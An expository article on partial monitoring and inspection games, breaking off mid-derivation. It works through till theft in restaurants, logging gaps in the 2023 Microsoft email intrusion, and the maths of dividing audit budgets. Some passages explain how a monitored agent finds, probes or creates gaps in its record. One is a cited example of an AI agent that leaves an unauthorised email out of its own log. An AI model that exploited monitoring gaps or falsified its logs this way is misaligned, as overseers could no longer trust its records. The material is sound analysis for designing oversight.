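# Partial monitoring when the monitored agent can choose what goes unrecorded

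## Recording only part of what an agent does

Partial monitoring is the practice of recording some of what a person, firm or computer system does and leaving the rest without a record. Tax offices audit a fraction of returns, companies log some of the events on their computers, and arms inspectors visit some sites on some days. Cost is the usual reason. Against accidents the practice works about as well as the share it covers, since accidents fall on the recorded and unrecorded parts alike. Its value is harder to judge against somebody who would rather leave no trace and who has some idea of where the record stops. A branch of game theory deals with that problem. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace it to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and list auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance among its later uses. (In machine-learning theory "partial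 monitoring" names a different problem, learning from incomplete feedback about the outcomes of one's actions, which Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand (2024) treat in *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring*.)

### A restaurant and its till

In American casual-dining restaurants, servers enter orders on a touchscreen till, which sends them to the kitchen and stores them in a database. Some servers steal, and in *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied the till data of 392 of these restaurants. The setting is ordinary enough to introduce the subject's terms.

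The *agent*, here the server, is the person, firm or AI system being monitored, and may act against the overseer's interests. The *overseer*, here the restaurant's management, decides what to record and review, and bears the cost. The *recorder*, here the till, is the device or software that writes the record.

A *channel* is a route, place, period or type of action available to the agent. Restaurant servers who steal have several. They can take cash for a drink and never enter the sale. They can enter it, take the money, and then void the order as a mistake or refund it as a complimentary meal. They can also move a drink one customer has paid for onto the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, reprint the first bill without it, and pocket the difference. This last method, known in the trade as the wagon wheel, was the most common theft in the data.

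*Coverage* is the share of actions that are recorded or, for a single channel, the probability that an action in that channel is recorded. It can differ sharply between neighbouring channels. For example, the till data included all the tips customers paid by card but no cash tips.

*Overhead* is the total burden of recording: capture, slower systems, storage, the time people spend on review, and lost privacy. Storage alone was a burden here, since the researchers' data took up more than a terabyte even though it came from a small part of the customer list of NCR, the company that supplies the tills. NCR deletes older data because it doesn't have space to store it.

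### Four kinds of gap

A *gap* is any action, period or channel for which no usable record exists. A gap can occur even when the recorder works perfectly. Most of the ways this happens appear in one well-documented case, an intrusion into Microsoft's email service in May and June 2023. A hacking group that investigators linked to China got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major computer incidents, describes what the victims could and could not reconstruct.

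Sometimes the recorder never captures the action, as when a server keeps a cash sale off the till. This also happened with the US Commerce Department's email. Microsoft kept a detailed log of access to mailbox items only for customers with a premium licence, which Commerce did not have. Microsoft switched the log on after an intrusion was discovered, but it could not supply entries for the preceding weeks because it had never collected them.

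A log can also record an action but omit the details that matter. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that calls a database, where the log records the call but not the query or the data that came back. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log holds. Microsoft's cheaper licence had this defect. It provided some logging but did not record when somebody read an individual message, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that follows the company's products. Commerce's gap belongs here if the action is a visit to the mailbox, since a thin record of that may exist, but under "never captured" if the action is the reading of one message, since there is no record of that.

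The overseer may delete a good record too soon. Microsoft put the start of the intrusion at 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, since logs were usually kept for 30 days and those showing earlier activity could already have been deleted.

The last kind of gap is a record that the overseer keeps but never reads, and the restaurants provide the best evidence of how much it can matter. During the study, all 392 of them adopted an NCR add-on that searches till transactions for signs of theft and sends managers a weekly report naming the server. The add-on captured no new data. NCR ran the same search on the months before each restaurant adopted it and found recorded thefts that no manager had seen. After the reports began, the theft they flagged fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Adoption dates followed the NCR installation crew's schedule and showed little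 relation to earlier theft, so the comparison between restaurants that had the reports and those still waiting is fairly clean.

Revenue rose by far more, $2,975 a week. Pierce and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Servers may have put more effort into selling once stealing paid less, or the reports may have deterred a much larger volume of theft that the software could not flag. They favour the first and point to a small rise in tips, which suggests better service. The till data cannot fully settle the question, because a sale that a server used to keep off the till and a new sale that she persuaded a customer to make both appear as extra revenue.

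The Board heard that in the Microsoft case, too, few organisations analysed the detailed email-access log closely. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had bought the premium licence and written its own alert rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", to search that log for unusual access. Microsoft responded to the criticism by giving standard customers access to these detailed logs and raising their default retention from 90 to 180 days, as Directions on Microsoft reported. Those changes address missing detail and early deletion, but they do not ensure that anyone reads the logs.

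Security standards set separate requirements for which events to log, what each entry must contain, how long to keep entries and how often to review them. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, reproduces the federal catalogue of controls, which has a control for each. Every entry must record what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. The catalogue leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in for the other three requirements, so two systems can both comply and have very different gaps in their monitoring.

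### What the agent can do about a gap

The discussion so far does not assume that the agent is trying to exploit anything. If it is, the damage depends on whether it knows where the gaps in the record are, can infer where they are, or can create them.

Monitored agents often know what goes unrecorded without having to investigate. A server knows that cash tips leave no trace in the till because she picks them up herself. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and whose visits the inspected party can count. After the last visit, the inspected party knows that no remaining period will be inspected. In the model, it then violates in each of those periods until it has committed every violation it intended.

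An agent without such knowledge can experiment. Suppose a server doesn't know whether anyone looks at voided orders. She voids one that a customer has paid for, and waits. If nothing happens, the till may not have recorded it, or nobody read the entry, or a manager read it and let it go. The third explanation is plausible, since most of the managers whom Pierce and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to fire servers who appeared in their reports, because training replacements is slow and expensive. It makes little difference to the server which explanation is true, because she still learns which actions have consequences. A channel that the overseer records and reads but never acts on is as useful to her as one that goes unrecorded. But if the overseer reads the record a month late, she may wrongly conclude that a channel is safe while evidence against her accumulates.

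Creating a gap requires some control over the recorder. The server who never enters a sale has that control, because the till stores only what she keys in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an AI agent that sends emails and writes its own log. In one history, the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so no rule based only on the log can distinguish them. Digital signatures do not solve this, because they protect *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, but not *completeness*, meaning that no event is missing. Completeness requires a *second writer*, a party outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. In a case Zhao constructs, the second writer is the mail gateway, which lists four emails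 where the agent's signed log lists three. The mismatch does not prove that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person might have sent it from the same account.

The intruders of 2023 show that an agent can have some of these powers and lack others. Microsoft believes that they weighed the information they wanted from each target against the probability of detection, as a strategic agent would. They could have learned from Microsoft's published comparison of plans that the detailed log came only with the premium service. It is much less clear that they knew which victims had bought it, because they read mail at the State Department, where the log was running and led to their detection. They apparently could not keep their activity out of the log where it was on. US government analysts who re-enacted the intrusion concluded that reading the mail unavoidably produced log entries.

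### Accidents and choices

Suppose a recorder has a 99% chance of capturing each action, independently of the others. Over 100 actions, the chance that it captures all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 63%. The chance that it misses all 100 is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

These numbers are good for catching accidents. The overseer will probably lose an entry, but a fault that keeps recurring is almost certain to be recorded at least once. Even a fault that occurs only twice has just a 1 in 10,000 chance of going unrecorded both times.

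If the agent knows which 1% of its actions the recorder misses, it can commit violations only in those actions, and the overseer will never record one, however often the agent acts. Coverage is still 99%, but that is the share of all actions recorded, and the overseer wants to know the share of violations recorded. The two shares match when the gaps are unrelated to what the agent is doing. An agent that times its violations to fall in the gaps breaks that condition.

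The calculation also assumes that a gap at one action makes a gap at the next no more likely. This fails constantly, with no strategy on anyone's part, because gaps come in blocks. Zhao's worked case includes a server that loses a whole hour of entries in a storage migration. At the Commerce Department the missing licence removed the detailed record for the entire period before Microsoft switched logging on. Keep the coverage at 99%, and the odds for 100 actions change a great deal with the size of the block:

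| How the gaps fall on 100 actions | At least one goes unrecorded | All 100 go unrecorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On each action separately | 63% | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| On blocks of ten | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| On all hundred together | 1% | 1% |
| Where the agent knows them to be, and it acts only there | certain | certain |

In each of the first three rows, the overseer loses an average of one action in a hundred. Losing actions in blocks makes it less likely that an episode has any gaps, but much more likely that the whole episode is missing. An overseer who can tolerate a few lost entries but not the loss of a whole episode has reason to worry about the third row even if the agent is honest. A long block also gives a dishonest agent time to notice the gap and use it.

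The best way to allocate protection depends on whether chance or an adversary decides which site suffers. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the two cases for a defender who divides a limited resource among several sites. The defender does best to concentrate on the sites where the resource has the most effect if chance decides, but to spread it so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an adversary does. The model is about defending places, but an overseer with a limited recording budget faces the same choice. Concentrating coverage on the channels with the worst accident record may leave a strategic agent another channel with little recording.

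### Games, random schedules and commitment

In mathematics, a *game* is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does. The smallest interesting case of von Stengel's inspection model has two days, one inspection and one possible violation. The inspected party gains 1 if it violates on a day without an inspection and loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and the inspector's payoff is always the opposite.

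No fixed plan works for the inspector, because the inspected party can safely violate on whichever day she never visits. She therefore needs a *mixed strategy*, a plan that assigns a probability to each action. Here she should visit on the first day with probability one third and on the second with probability two thirds. If the inspected party violates on the first day, it gets 1 with probability two thirds and −1 with probability one third, an average of 1/3. If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspector has already used her visit, in which case it violates on the second day and gets 1. Otherwise she is certain to come on the second day, so it behaves and gets 0. The average is again 1/3, so it has no reason to prefer either course. It must also randomise, violating on the first day with probability one third, because the inspector could exploit any predictable habit.

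These two strategies form an *equilibrium*, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. With one inspection in two days, the inspected party gains 1/3, compared with 1 if there were no inspections and nothing if there were one every day.

The odds are the *schedule*, and the day the inspector actually picks is the *draw*. In this example, the inspected party can know the schedule, because the inspector is protected as long as that party doesn't know the draw. For the same reason, if an agent cannot tell which 1% of its actions will go unrecorded, 99% coverage does give a 99% chance of recording any action it wants to hide.

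An inspector may even want to announce its policy in advance. Under *commitment*, the overseer fixes and announces its policy first, and the agent responds to it. In the version of von Stengel's game where a detected violation leaves both sides worse off than legal conduct would, committing to the same odds improves the inspector's result, because the inspected party then acts legally for as long as inspections remain. Those odds already leave it with nothing to gain from a violation, so even a slightly higher chance of inspection would make legal conduct the better choice. The commitment is hard to keep, however, because an inspector who expects legal conduct would rather skip the inspection, and if the other side suspects this, the announcement no longer deters it.

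The *deterrence threshold* is the lowest probability of being recorded at which an agent no longer expects to gain from a violation. It depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose, so an agent with several channels can face a different threshold in each.

Take an agent with three channels, A, B and C. A violation that goes unrecorded is worth 8 to it in A, 4 in B and 2 in C. If the overseer records the violation, in any channel, the agent gets none of that and pays a penalty of 8. It can use one channel or stay honest, and honesty brings 0. In a channel worth *v* that the overseer records with probability *p*, a violation therefore brings the agent on average

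(1 − *p*) × *v* − 8*p*.

"Records" here means that the entry exists, contains the needed details, survives and reaches somebody who acts on it. If the recorder captures everything in channel A but the staff read only one entry in ten, *p* is 0.1. The agent knows the three probabilities but not the draw. The overseer does not have the resources to record all three channels all the time, so covering more of A means covering less of B or C.

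## Dividing a recording budget among channels

The amount of recording needed to deter an agent is easiest to work out for one channel, so this example uses only channel A. On each occasion, the overseer chooses whether to record A and the agent chooses whether to commit a violation, without knowing each other's choice. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) gives an inspector two aims: to deter violations and, where that fails, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. Both aims can be represented in a payoff table once the overseer's costs are assigned numbers. Suppose that recording costs the overseer 1, that an unrecorded violation does 10 worth of damage, and that a record arrives in time to undo the damage.

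### One channel

| | Agent stays honest | Agent violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer records A | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer −1, agent −8 |
| Overseer does not record A | overseer 0, agent 0 | overseer −10, agent 8 |

As in the game with two days and one inspection, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise. Each side chooses probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

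The agent is indifferent when 8(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 0, so the overseer records half the time. The overseer is indifferent when the average damage from not recording equals the cost of recording. If the agent violates with probability *q*, that means 10*q* = 1, so the agent violates one time in ten.

For any gain *v* and penalty *f*, the agent's condition is

(1 − *p*) × *v* − *p* × *f* = 0, which gives *p* = *v* / (*v* + *f*).

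The deterrence threshold is the lowest probability of recording that deters the agent, and it depends only on how the penalty compares with the gain. A penalty equal to the gain puts the threshold at one half, and a penalty nine times the gain puts it at one tenth. If the agent loses the gain but faces no further penalty, the threshold is 1, and only recording with certainty deters it. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, use the same rule with the gain set to 1 and the penalty to *c*, so their threshold is 1/(1 + *c*).

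In equilibrium, raising the penalty in channel A from 8 to 72 cuts the overseer's recording from 50% to 10% of occasions, but the agent still violates one time in ten, because that rate depends on the overseer's costs, not on the penalty. The overseer saves nothing overall, since its spending on recording falls by 0.4 but unrecorded violations do 0.4 more damage. A heavier penalty helps only an overseer who can commit to a recording probability slightly above the threshold. The agent then stays honest, and the overseer keeps the saving. The calculations below assume this kind of commitment unless otherwise stated.

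### Three channels and one agent

With a penalty of 8 everywhere, the thresholds are 8/16 = 0.50 in A, 4/12 = 0.33 in B and 2/10 = 0.20 in C. They add up to 1.03, so an overseer can remove every reason to violate by recording one channel on most occasions and two on about 3% of occasions, instead of all three every time.

Now cut the budget to exactly 1, so that the overseer records one channel per occasion and chooses it by lot. Full deterrence is just out of reach, and the best the overseer can do against the agent is to make its most profitable violation as poor as possible. If one channel pays the agent more than another, the agent uses the better one, and some of the coverage on the worse one is idle. The overseer should move that coverage across until all three channels pay the same amount, *u*. Coverage in each channel is then (*v* − *u*)/(*v* + 8), and the three figures have to add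 up to the budget:

(8 − *u*)/16 + (4 − *u*)/12 + (2 − *u*)/10 = 1.

The solution is *u* ≈ 0.14. Other ways to spend the same budget do much worse:

| How the overseer spends a budget of 1 | Coverage of A, B, C | Agent's best channel | Agent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always record the most valuable channel | 1, 0, 0 | B | 4 |
| Split evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 2.67 |
| Split in proportion to the gain | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | B or C | 0.57 |
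| Equalise the agent's payoff | 0.49, 0.32, 0.19 | any | 0.14 |

Someone who ranks channels by risk and records them in that order until the budget runs out would naturally always record A. This makes A perfectly safe, but it gives A twice the coverage it needs and leaves B unprotected.

The equalised split still doesn't deter the agent, since its payoff is 0.14 from dishonesty and 0 from honesty. A real agent might not bother for so little, and a little effort or guilt would offset the gain. In the model, though, a budget 3% short of the required total lowers the agent's payoff without making it any more honest.

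Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, solve this problem for any number of sites and any budget. The budget should first go entirely to the most tempting site, until that site is no better for the agent than the next most tempting one. In the three-channel example, this takes 0.25 of coverage in A and cuts the agent's payoff from 8 to 4. The next 0.29 is split between A and B and brings the payoff down to 2. The last 0.49 is split among all three channels and brings it to 0. Each step takes more coverage per unit of payoff than the one before, because the overseer has to reduce the payoff from more channels at once. Ten more channels like C would therefore add 2.0 to the coverage needed for full deterrence, though none of them is worth much to the agent.

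So far, every channel has cost the same to record. Suppose instead that recording costs 3 in A and 1 each in B and C, so recording everything costs 5. The thresholds don't change, because the agent doesn't care what recording costs the overseer. Full deterrence costs 3 × 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.20 = 2.03. That is 41% of the cost of recording everything, up from 34% with equal costs, because the expensive channel also needs the most coverage. If C were the expensive channel, full deterrence would cost 1.43, or 29%. The overseer can't save money by recording less of A without giving up full deterrence. Cutting A's coverage from 0.50 to 0.40 would save 0.3, but the agent would then get 1.6 from violating there.

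### Choosing the punishment as well

A heavier penalty reduces the coverage an overseer needs. In the three-channel example, raising the penalty from 8 to 8.5 lowers the sum of the thresholds to 0.995, just within the budget of 1. If heavier penalties had no drawbacks, the overseer could keep raising the penalty and record almost nothing.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models how an organization can divide audits among targets when punishing violations also harms the organization. The main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital can audit one of several targets, and it announces the probability of auditing each one and a level of punishment. Harsher punishment does the hospital proportionally more harm, even if nobody breaks the rules, because staff who work in fear are less productive. The employee then violates the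 target with the highest expected benefit. Outsiders, such as journalists or regulators, expose violations that the audit misses, which harms the hospital more than finding them itself. In the basic version the employee always commits a violation, but a dummy target worth nothing can represent the choice not to.

Blocki and colleagues' main result is an algorithm for choosing the audit probabilities and the punishment together. It finds a policy within any chosen margin of the best one, in time that grows polynomially with the number of targets and the precision of the inputs. If the punishment is fixed, finding the best probabilities is a routine linear programming problem. When the hospital chooses both, the audit probability multiplies the punishment in the employee's payoff, so standard linear programming methods no longer apply. A simple search over punishment levels may settle on the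 wrong one, because the hospital's payoff can rise, fall and rise again as the punishment increases.

Under the best policy, every target except the one the agent attacks gets either no audits or just enough to make it exactly as attractive as the attacked one. The algorithm finds this policy by considering each target the overseer might steer the agent towards and comparing the results. The choice of target matters because the damage from a violation may have little to do with what the agent gains. At the equalised split of 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19, the agent is indifferent between A, B and C. If a violation in C does the least damage, the overseer can move 0.001 of coverage from C to the other two. The agent then strictly prefers C, and its payoff rises by only about 0.01.

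*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, a 2015 sequel by Blocki, Christin and colleagues, allows for several auditors, each of whom can check only some targets. For example, a manager may review only her own staff, and a privacy specialist may not be competent to review finance. The overseer then can't move the budget freely among channels. Suppose the overseer in the three-channel example has a total budget of 1.2, which is above 1.03, but 0.8 of it pays for a reviewer who can read only A's records. The remaining 0.4 is less than the 0.53 that B and C need, and the agent can still make 0.73 in either. The sequel shows that an overseer can efficiently compute a nearly optimal policy under conditions that cover both hierarchical and specialist audits.

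A small preliminary check can make an audit budget more effective. Liu and Shen, in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, divide auditing into two stages. The overseer first looks for clues at some targets, then decides which targets to audit fully. The overseer knows that the first stage can raise false alarms and miss violations. When the audit decision for each target depends only on the clue found there, the overseer loses nothing by always auditing a target that shows a clue. In experiments with their model, even a small budget for the first stage considerably improved the overseer's result.

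Suppose a quick check of channel A flags 80% of violations and 10% of honest actions. If the overseer runs the check on 62.5% of occasions and fully reviews everything it flags, a violation faces a full review with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is A's threshold. An honest agent faces one on only 6.25% of occasions. Without the check, the overseer would need to do full reviews on half of all occasions. This saving depends on the two flag rates staying constant, as Liu and Shen assume, but an agent who learns what the quick check looks for may be able to avoid triggering it.

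### Many agents who pick the worst outcome

Indifference caused no trouble in the examples so far, because a small adjustment could always break the tie. These models usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the overseer prefers. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, instead assume that when several equilibria are possible, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the overseer. The agents in their model are a large population of people who claim benefits or credit and may misstate their circumstances. The overseer announces an audit probability for each level of claim, and a false claimant who is audited pays a penalty at least as large as the payment.

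In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If claims are audited with probability *p*, a false claim brings 2 − 4*p* and an honest one brings 1, so lying is more profitable only when *p* is below 1/4. Audits cost 1 each, and the agency values a correct award at 3 or 4 and an incorrect one at nothing. With *p* slightly above 1/4, everybody is honest and the agency's payoff is close to 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 1/4, the low-entitlement applicants are indifferent, they all lie, and the payoff is 0.25. There is no best policy, because the agency always gains a little by moving closer to 1/4 but loses most of its payoff if it gets there. In the three-channel example too, an overseer who fears the worst should exceed 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20.

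In the general solution, claimants entitled to less than a cut-off make whichever false claim is most profitable after allowing for audits, and those entitled to more are honest. A nearly optimal policy spends nothing on auditing claims below the cut-off, since nobody gains by making them falsely. It makes the false claims above the cut-off almost equally profitable, but leaves one slightly more profitable than the rest so that the overseer knows which one people will choose. Das and colleagues give an algorithm for finding such a policy whose running time grows with the square of the number of claim levels.

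Sometimes the overseer's best policy is to tolerate lying. If most applicants are entitled to the top payment, auditing all the top claims to catch a few false ones can cost more than paying everyone the top amount. The overseer gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before setting the audit probabilities, provided that penalties rise no faster, proportionally, than payments.

When the budget is fixed, multiple agents can dilute the coverage by violating together, a risk that doesn't arise with one agent. Suppose the agency in the same example can afford to audit one applicant in five. If everybody is honest, only half of them claim 2, so the agency can audit 40% of those claims, which is enough to deter lying. If everybody claims 2, the same budget covers only 20% of the claims, which is below the 1/4 needed to deter lying. Both outcomes are stable, and the pessimistic assumption is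 that the second occurs. Das and colleagues prove that below a certain budget (here, one audit for every four applicants), universal lying is an equilibrium whatever the overseer's policy. In that case, the overseer should spend the entire budget on the top claims, simply to recover penalties.

### Budgets too small to deter everyone

An overseer who can't deter everyone must choose between protecting some channels fully and protecting all of them partly. Suppose there are two channels, each with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 0.5. The deterrence threshold in each is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so full deterrence takes a budget of 1.33, but only 1 is available.

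Suppose first that each channel has its own agent, who can't use the other. An even split of 0.5 and 0.5 leaves each of them an average of 0.25 from violating, and both violate. Coverage of 0.67 and 0.33 deters one of them. Solan and Zhao give the same result for a single inspector with two short-sighted agents: when the penalty is smaller than the gain, the inspector can deter at most one of them in any period. (Agents who care about the future are easier to control, because the inspector can make later inspections depend on past conduct.)

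Judging the overseer by the number of recorded violations favors the even split, even though it leads to twice as much misconduct. Under the even split, the agent commits two violations and the overseer records one of them on average, whereas under the concentrated policy the agent commits one violation and the overseer records it a third of the time.

Now suppose that a single agent can use either channel. It makes a profit of 0.25 under the even split and 0.50 under the concentrated policy, where it uses the less covered channel. The concentrated policy therefore doubles the agent's profit, even though it halved the number of violations when the agents were tied to their channels.

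The three-channel example changes in the same way when each channel has a separate agent. With a budget of 1, the equalised split is the worst choice in the table for deterrence, because it falls just short of all three thresholds and deters nobody. Covering A and B to their thresholds takes 0.83 of the budget and deters two of the three agents. Against a single mobile agent, however, that policy leaves 0.17 for C, where the agent gets a payoff of 0.33, compared with 0.14 under the equalised split.

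Economists have studied the case of tied agents through police crackdowns. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine a population of 100, half with brown eyes and half with blue. Fifty people obey the law whatever the police do, and the other fifty offend unless detection is certain. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, everybody has a 50% chance of being checked, and 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and no one with blue eyes, the number falls to 25. Eye colour is unrelated to crime and serves only to divide the population into a group that is certain to be detected and a group that is certain not to be.

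Whether dividing people up like this works depends on how the share of violators falls as coverage rises. If each extra bit of coverage deters fewer people than the last, it is best to spread coverage evenly. If coverage does little until it nears a level at which many people give up, the overseer should raise some people to that level and leave the rest below it. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that two levels of coverage are always enough, and that a growing budget should enlarge the heavily covered group instead of changing either level. A fifty-first check adds one more citizen to the group that the police always check and reduces the expected number of crimes from 25 to 24.5.

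The theory has been applied to speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where the police announced some of their radar controls in advance, naming a stretch of motorway and a six-hour period but not the position of the radar. The announcements rotated over roads and times fairly mechanically, with no apparent connection to where people were most inclined to speed. The data cover 6.5 million passing cars and 206,146 tickets between 2000 and 2003. The police could issue only a limited number of tickets a year, which strengthened the case for concentrating the controls. Drivers slow down where they expect a control, so a heavily watched stretch produces few tickets for the amount of watching, and the police rarely watch the stretches where more people speed.

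*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies similar reasoning to how much of an exam a school should reveal in advance. The answer depends on how hard students find it to learn. If they find it hard, the school should concentrate their incentive to study by announcing exactly what the test will cover. If the exam could include anything, the chance that a given topic comes up would be too small to make these students study it.

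All of this assumes, as Eeckhout and colleagues state, that agents can't easily move from the heavily covered group to the other one. People can't change their eye colour, for example. A driver who slows down on a watched motorway may have no particular reason to drive faster on another one, but a thief who finds one warehouse guarded may well try the next. In the two-channel example, the agent switches channels if doing so costs it less than 0.50, its payoff from the less covered channel under the concentrated policy. Otherwise it stays where it is and behaves. Concentrating protection can therefore also be justified against an adversary who is stuck in one place, which qualifies the standard advice to spread protection against adversaries and concentrate it against accidents.

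A delay in noticing the monitoring can also keep agents from moving elsewhere. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, who ran a randomised trial of a campaign against drunk driving with the police in India, point out that offenders may take a while to notice that a campaign has started. Until they do, the police can work intensively in the most productive places without displacing offences to other places. An overseer has no such period if the agent learns the monitoring plans a day in advance.

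### Known gains, collectable penalties, rational agents

To use the formula *v*/(*v* + *f*), the overseer must know what a violation is worth to the agent. This is realistic for benefit claims, where the overseer sets the payment, but much less so for a stolen file. Suppose the overseer covers all three channels at their thresholds, but B is worth 6 to the agent, not 4. The agent then gains 1.33 on average by violating in B, and the coverage of A and C no longer deters it. A single underestimate can cause this because a mobile agent looks for the channel that the overseer has undervalued.

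The overseer can allow for some error in its estimates of the agent's gains without recording much more. Setting coverage as if every gain were 25% larger raises the total from 1.03 to 1.18, about 14% more recording. Blocki and colleagues concede in their sequel that nobody knows the inputs to such games with certainty, and say this is why practitioners do not use high-precision inputs. The overseer may also be able to learn from its own policy. When police cover two similar groups at different levels, the difference between the groups' crime rates shows the effect of coverage, and Eeckhout and colleagues use this to estimate the effect of a larger budget without knowing what anybody gains from crime. The method needs comparable groups and a way to count violations in the less covered one, which is difficult if the only evidence of a violation is the record that the overseer chose not to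 make.

Penalties are often smaller than would be ideal in the model. Solan and Zhao observe that fines for detected violations are typically low in practice. Most US states limit what a regulator can charge a firm per day, there are ethical objections to enormous fines, and a system that sometimes convicts the innocent does more harm when the fines are large. Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence directly, because honest agents risk the penalty too. If the overseer mistakenly imposes the full penalty for 20% of the honest actions it records in channel A, the threshold there rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Deutsch and colleagues cite a model by Haphuriwat and colleagues in which inspectors will probably have to inspect everything unless they can threaten heavy retaliation.

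Recording deters violations only if management also penalizes them. If management acts on only 40% of the violations it records in channel A, then even recording everything gives an effective penalty probability of 0.40, below the threshold of 0.50, and the agent still makes 1.6 on average. The restaurant managers who hesitated to fire thieving servers had a similar problem. Blocki and colleagues list the cost of replacing dismissed staff as one reason punishment is expensive for the overseer.

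The agent in these models knows the odds, calculates averages correctly and commits any violation it expects to gain from. People who overestimate the chance of detection will comply even when coverage is below the threshold. Criminologists have explained the effect of crackdowns in this way, as a bluff that leaves offenders overestimating the risk after the police have gone. Eeckhout and colleagues designed their model to show that crackdowns can work without any such mistake. Agents can also underestimate the risk, and an agent that doesn't know coverage has risen has no reason to change its behaviour. One advantage of equalised coverage is that an agent gains nothing by correcting a mistake about which channel is best, since the expected gain is the same on all of them. Equalised coverage still depends on the agent knowing roughly how much recording there is.

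### When more inspection makes the inspector worse off

A larger budget can do harm, as Deutsch and colleagues show with an example of a game without commitment, where the inspector and the agent choose at the same time. There are seven sites, worth 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7 to the agent, and each unit of inspection at a site reduces the agent's expected gain there by 1. A budget of 122 is enough to deter the agent at every site.

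With a budget below 5, the inspector watches only the first site, and the agent still violates there because it gains more than the 25 it would get at the second. Each unit of inspection is worth 10 to the inspector when it covers a violation at the first site and 20 at the second, so just below a budget of 5 the inspector's return is almost 50. At 5, the two sites become equally attractive to the agent. Just above 5, the agent commits two thirds of its violations at the first site and one third at the second, the only split that makes a unit of inspection worth the same at both. Each unit is then worth 6.67, and the inspector's return drops to about 33. The return doesn't get back to 50 until the budget reaches 7.5, so an inspector with a budget just below 5 would turn down an increase to 6 or 7. The return drops in the same way at every budget where the agent begins to violate at another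 site.

The size of the paradox depends on what counts as the inspector's payoff. Deutsch and colleagues measure what the inspections recover and leave out the basic damage a violation does, which also changes when the agent switches sites. If that damage is included, at 500 for the first site and 600 for the second, the inspector's average loss jumps from 450 to 500 as the budget passes 5. If the damage is 1,000 at the first site and 600 at the second, the loss falls from 950 to 833, so the larger budget helps. The agent's payoff never rises with the budget in either case. The inspector can be worse off when the agent moves to a site where violations are more harmful or where inspection had not yet begun.

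A larger budget would not hurt an inspector who could commit to a policy, because it could announce the policy it would have followed with the smaller budget and leave the rest of the money unspent. Das and colleagues model an overseer that does commit, and prove that cheaper audits and heavier penalties can never make it worse off. If the inspector cannot commit, the agent expects it to use whatever money it has, and the inspector can change that expectation only by refusing the extra money.

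## When to record, and what the agent may know about the schedule

Periods of time, unlike places, come in order, so if an inspector has a fixed number of visits, the agent can wait until she has used them all. She has to decide how many visits to hold back and how much the agent may know about when she will make them.

### One violation, several periods

Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation modelled this problem in 1962 to think about checks on arms control treaties. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can inspect in *m* of *n* periods, and the agent may commit at most one violation. The agent knows *m* and learns of each inspection as it happens. As in the earlier two-day example, the agent gets 1 for a missed violation, −1 for a caught one and 0 for none, and the inspector gets the opposite.

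Let *V*(*n*, *m*) be the agent's average gain when both sides play as well as they can. Two cases need no calculation. If the inspector has no inspections left, the agent violates safely and gains 1. If she has enough for every remaining period, the agent complies and gains 0.

In every other case, suppose she inspects today with probability *p*. A violation today then brings the agent, on average,

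(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.

Waiting until tomorrow brings it

*p* × *V*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(*n* − 1, *m*),

because an inspection today leaves her with one fewer. The inspector's best *p* makes these two amounts equal. If violating today paid more, she should raise *p*. If waiting paid more, she should lower *p* and save the inspection.

For two periods and one inspection, the condition is *p* = 1 − 2*p*, which again gives *p* = 1/3 and an average gain of 1/3.

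The three-period case uses that answer. With one inspection, the condition is *p* + (1 − *p*)/3 = 1 − 2*p*, so the inspector visits on the first day with probability 1/4 and the agent gains 1/2. With two inspections, the condition is *p*/3 = 1 − 2*p*, so she visits on the first day with probability 3/7 and the agent gains 1/7.

Dresher found a formula that gives the answer without working through the shorter games:

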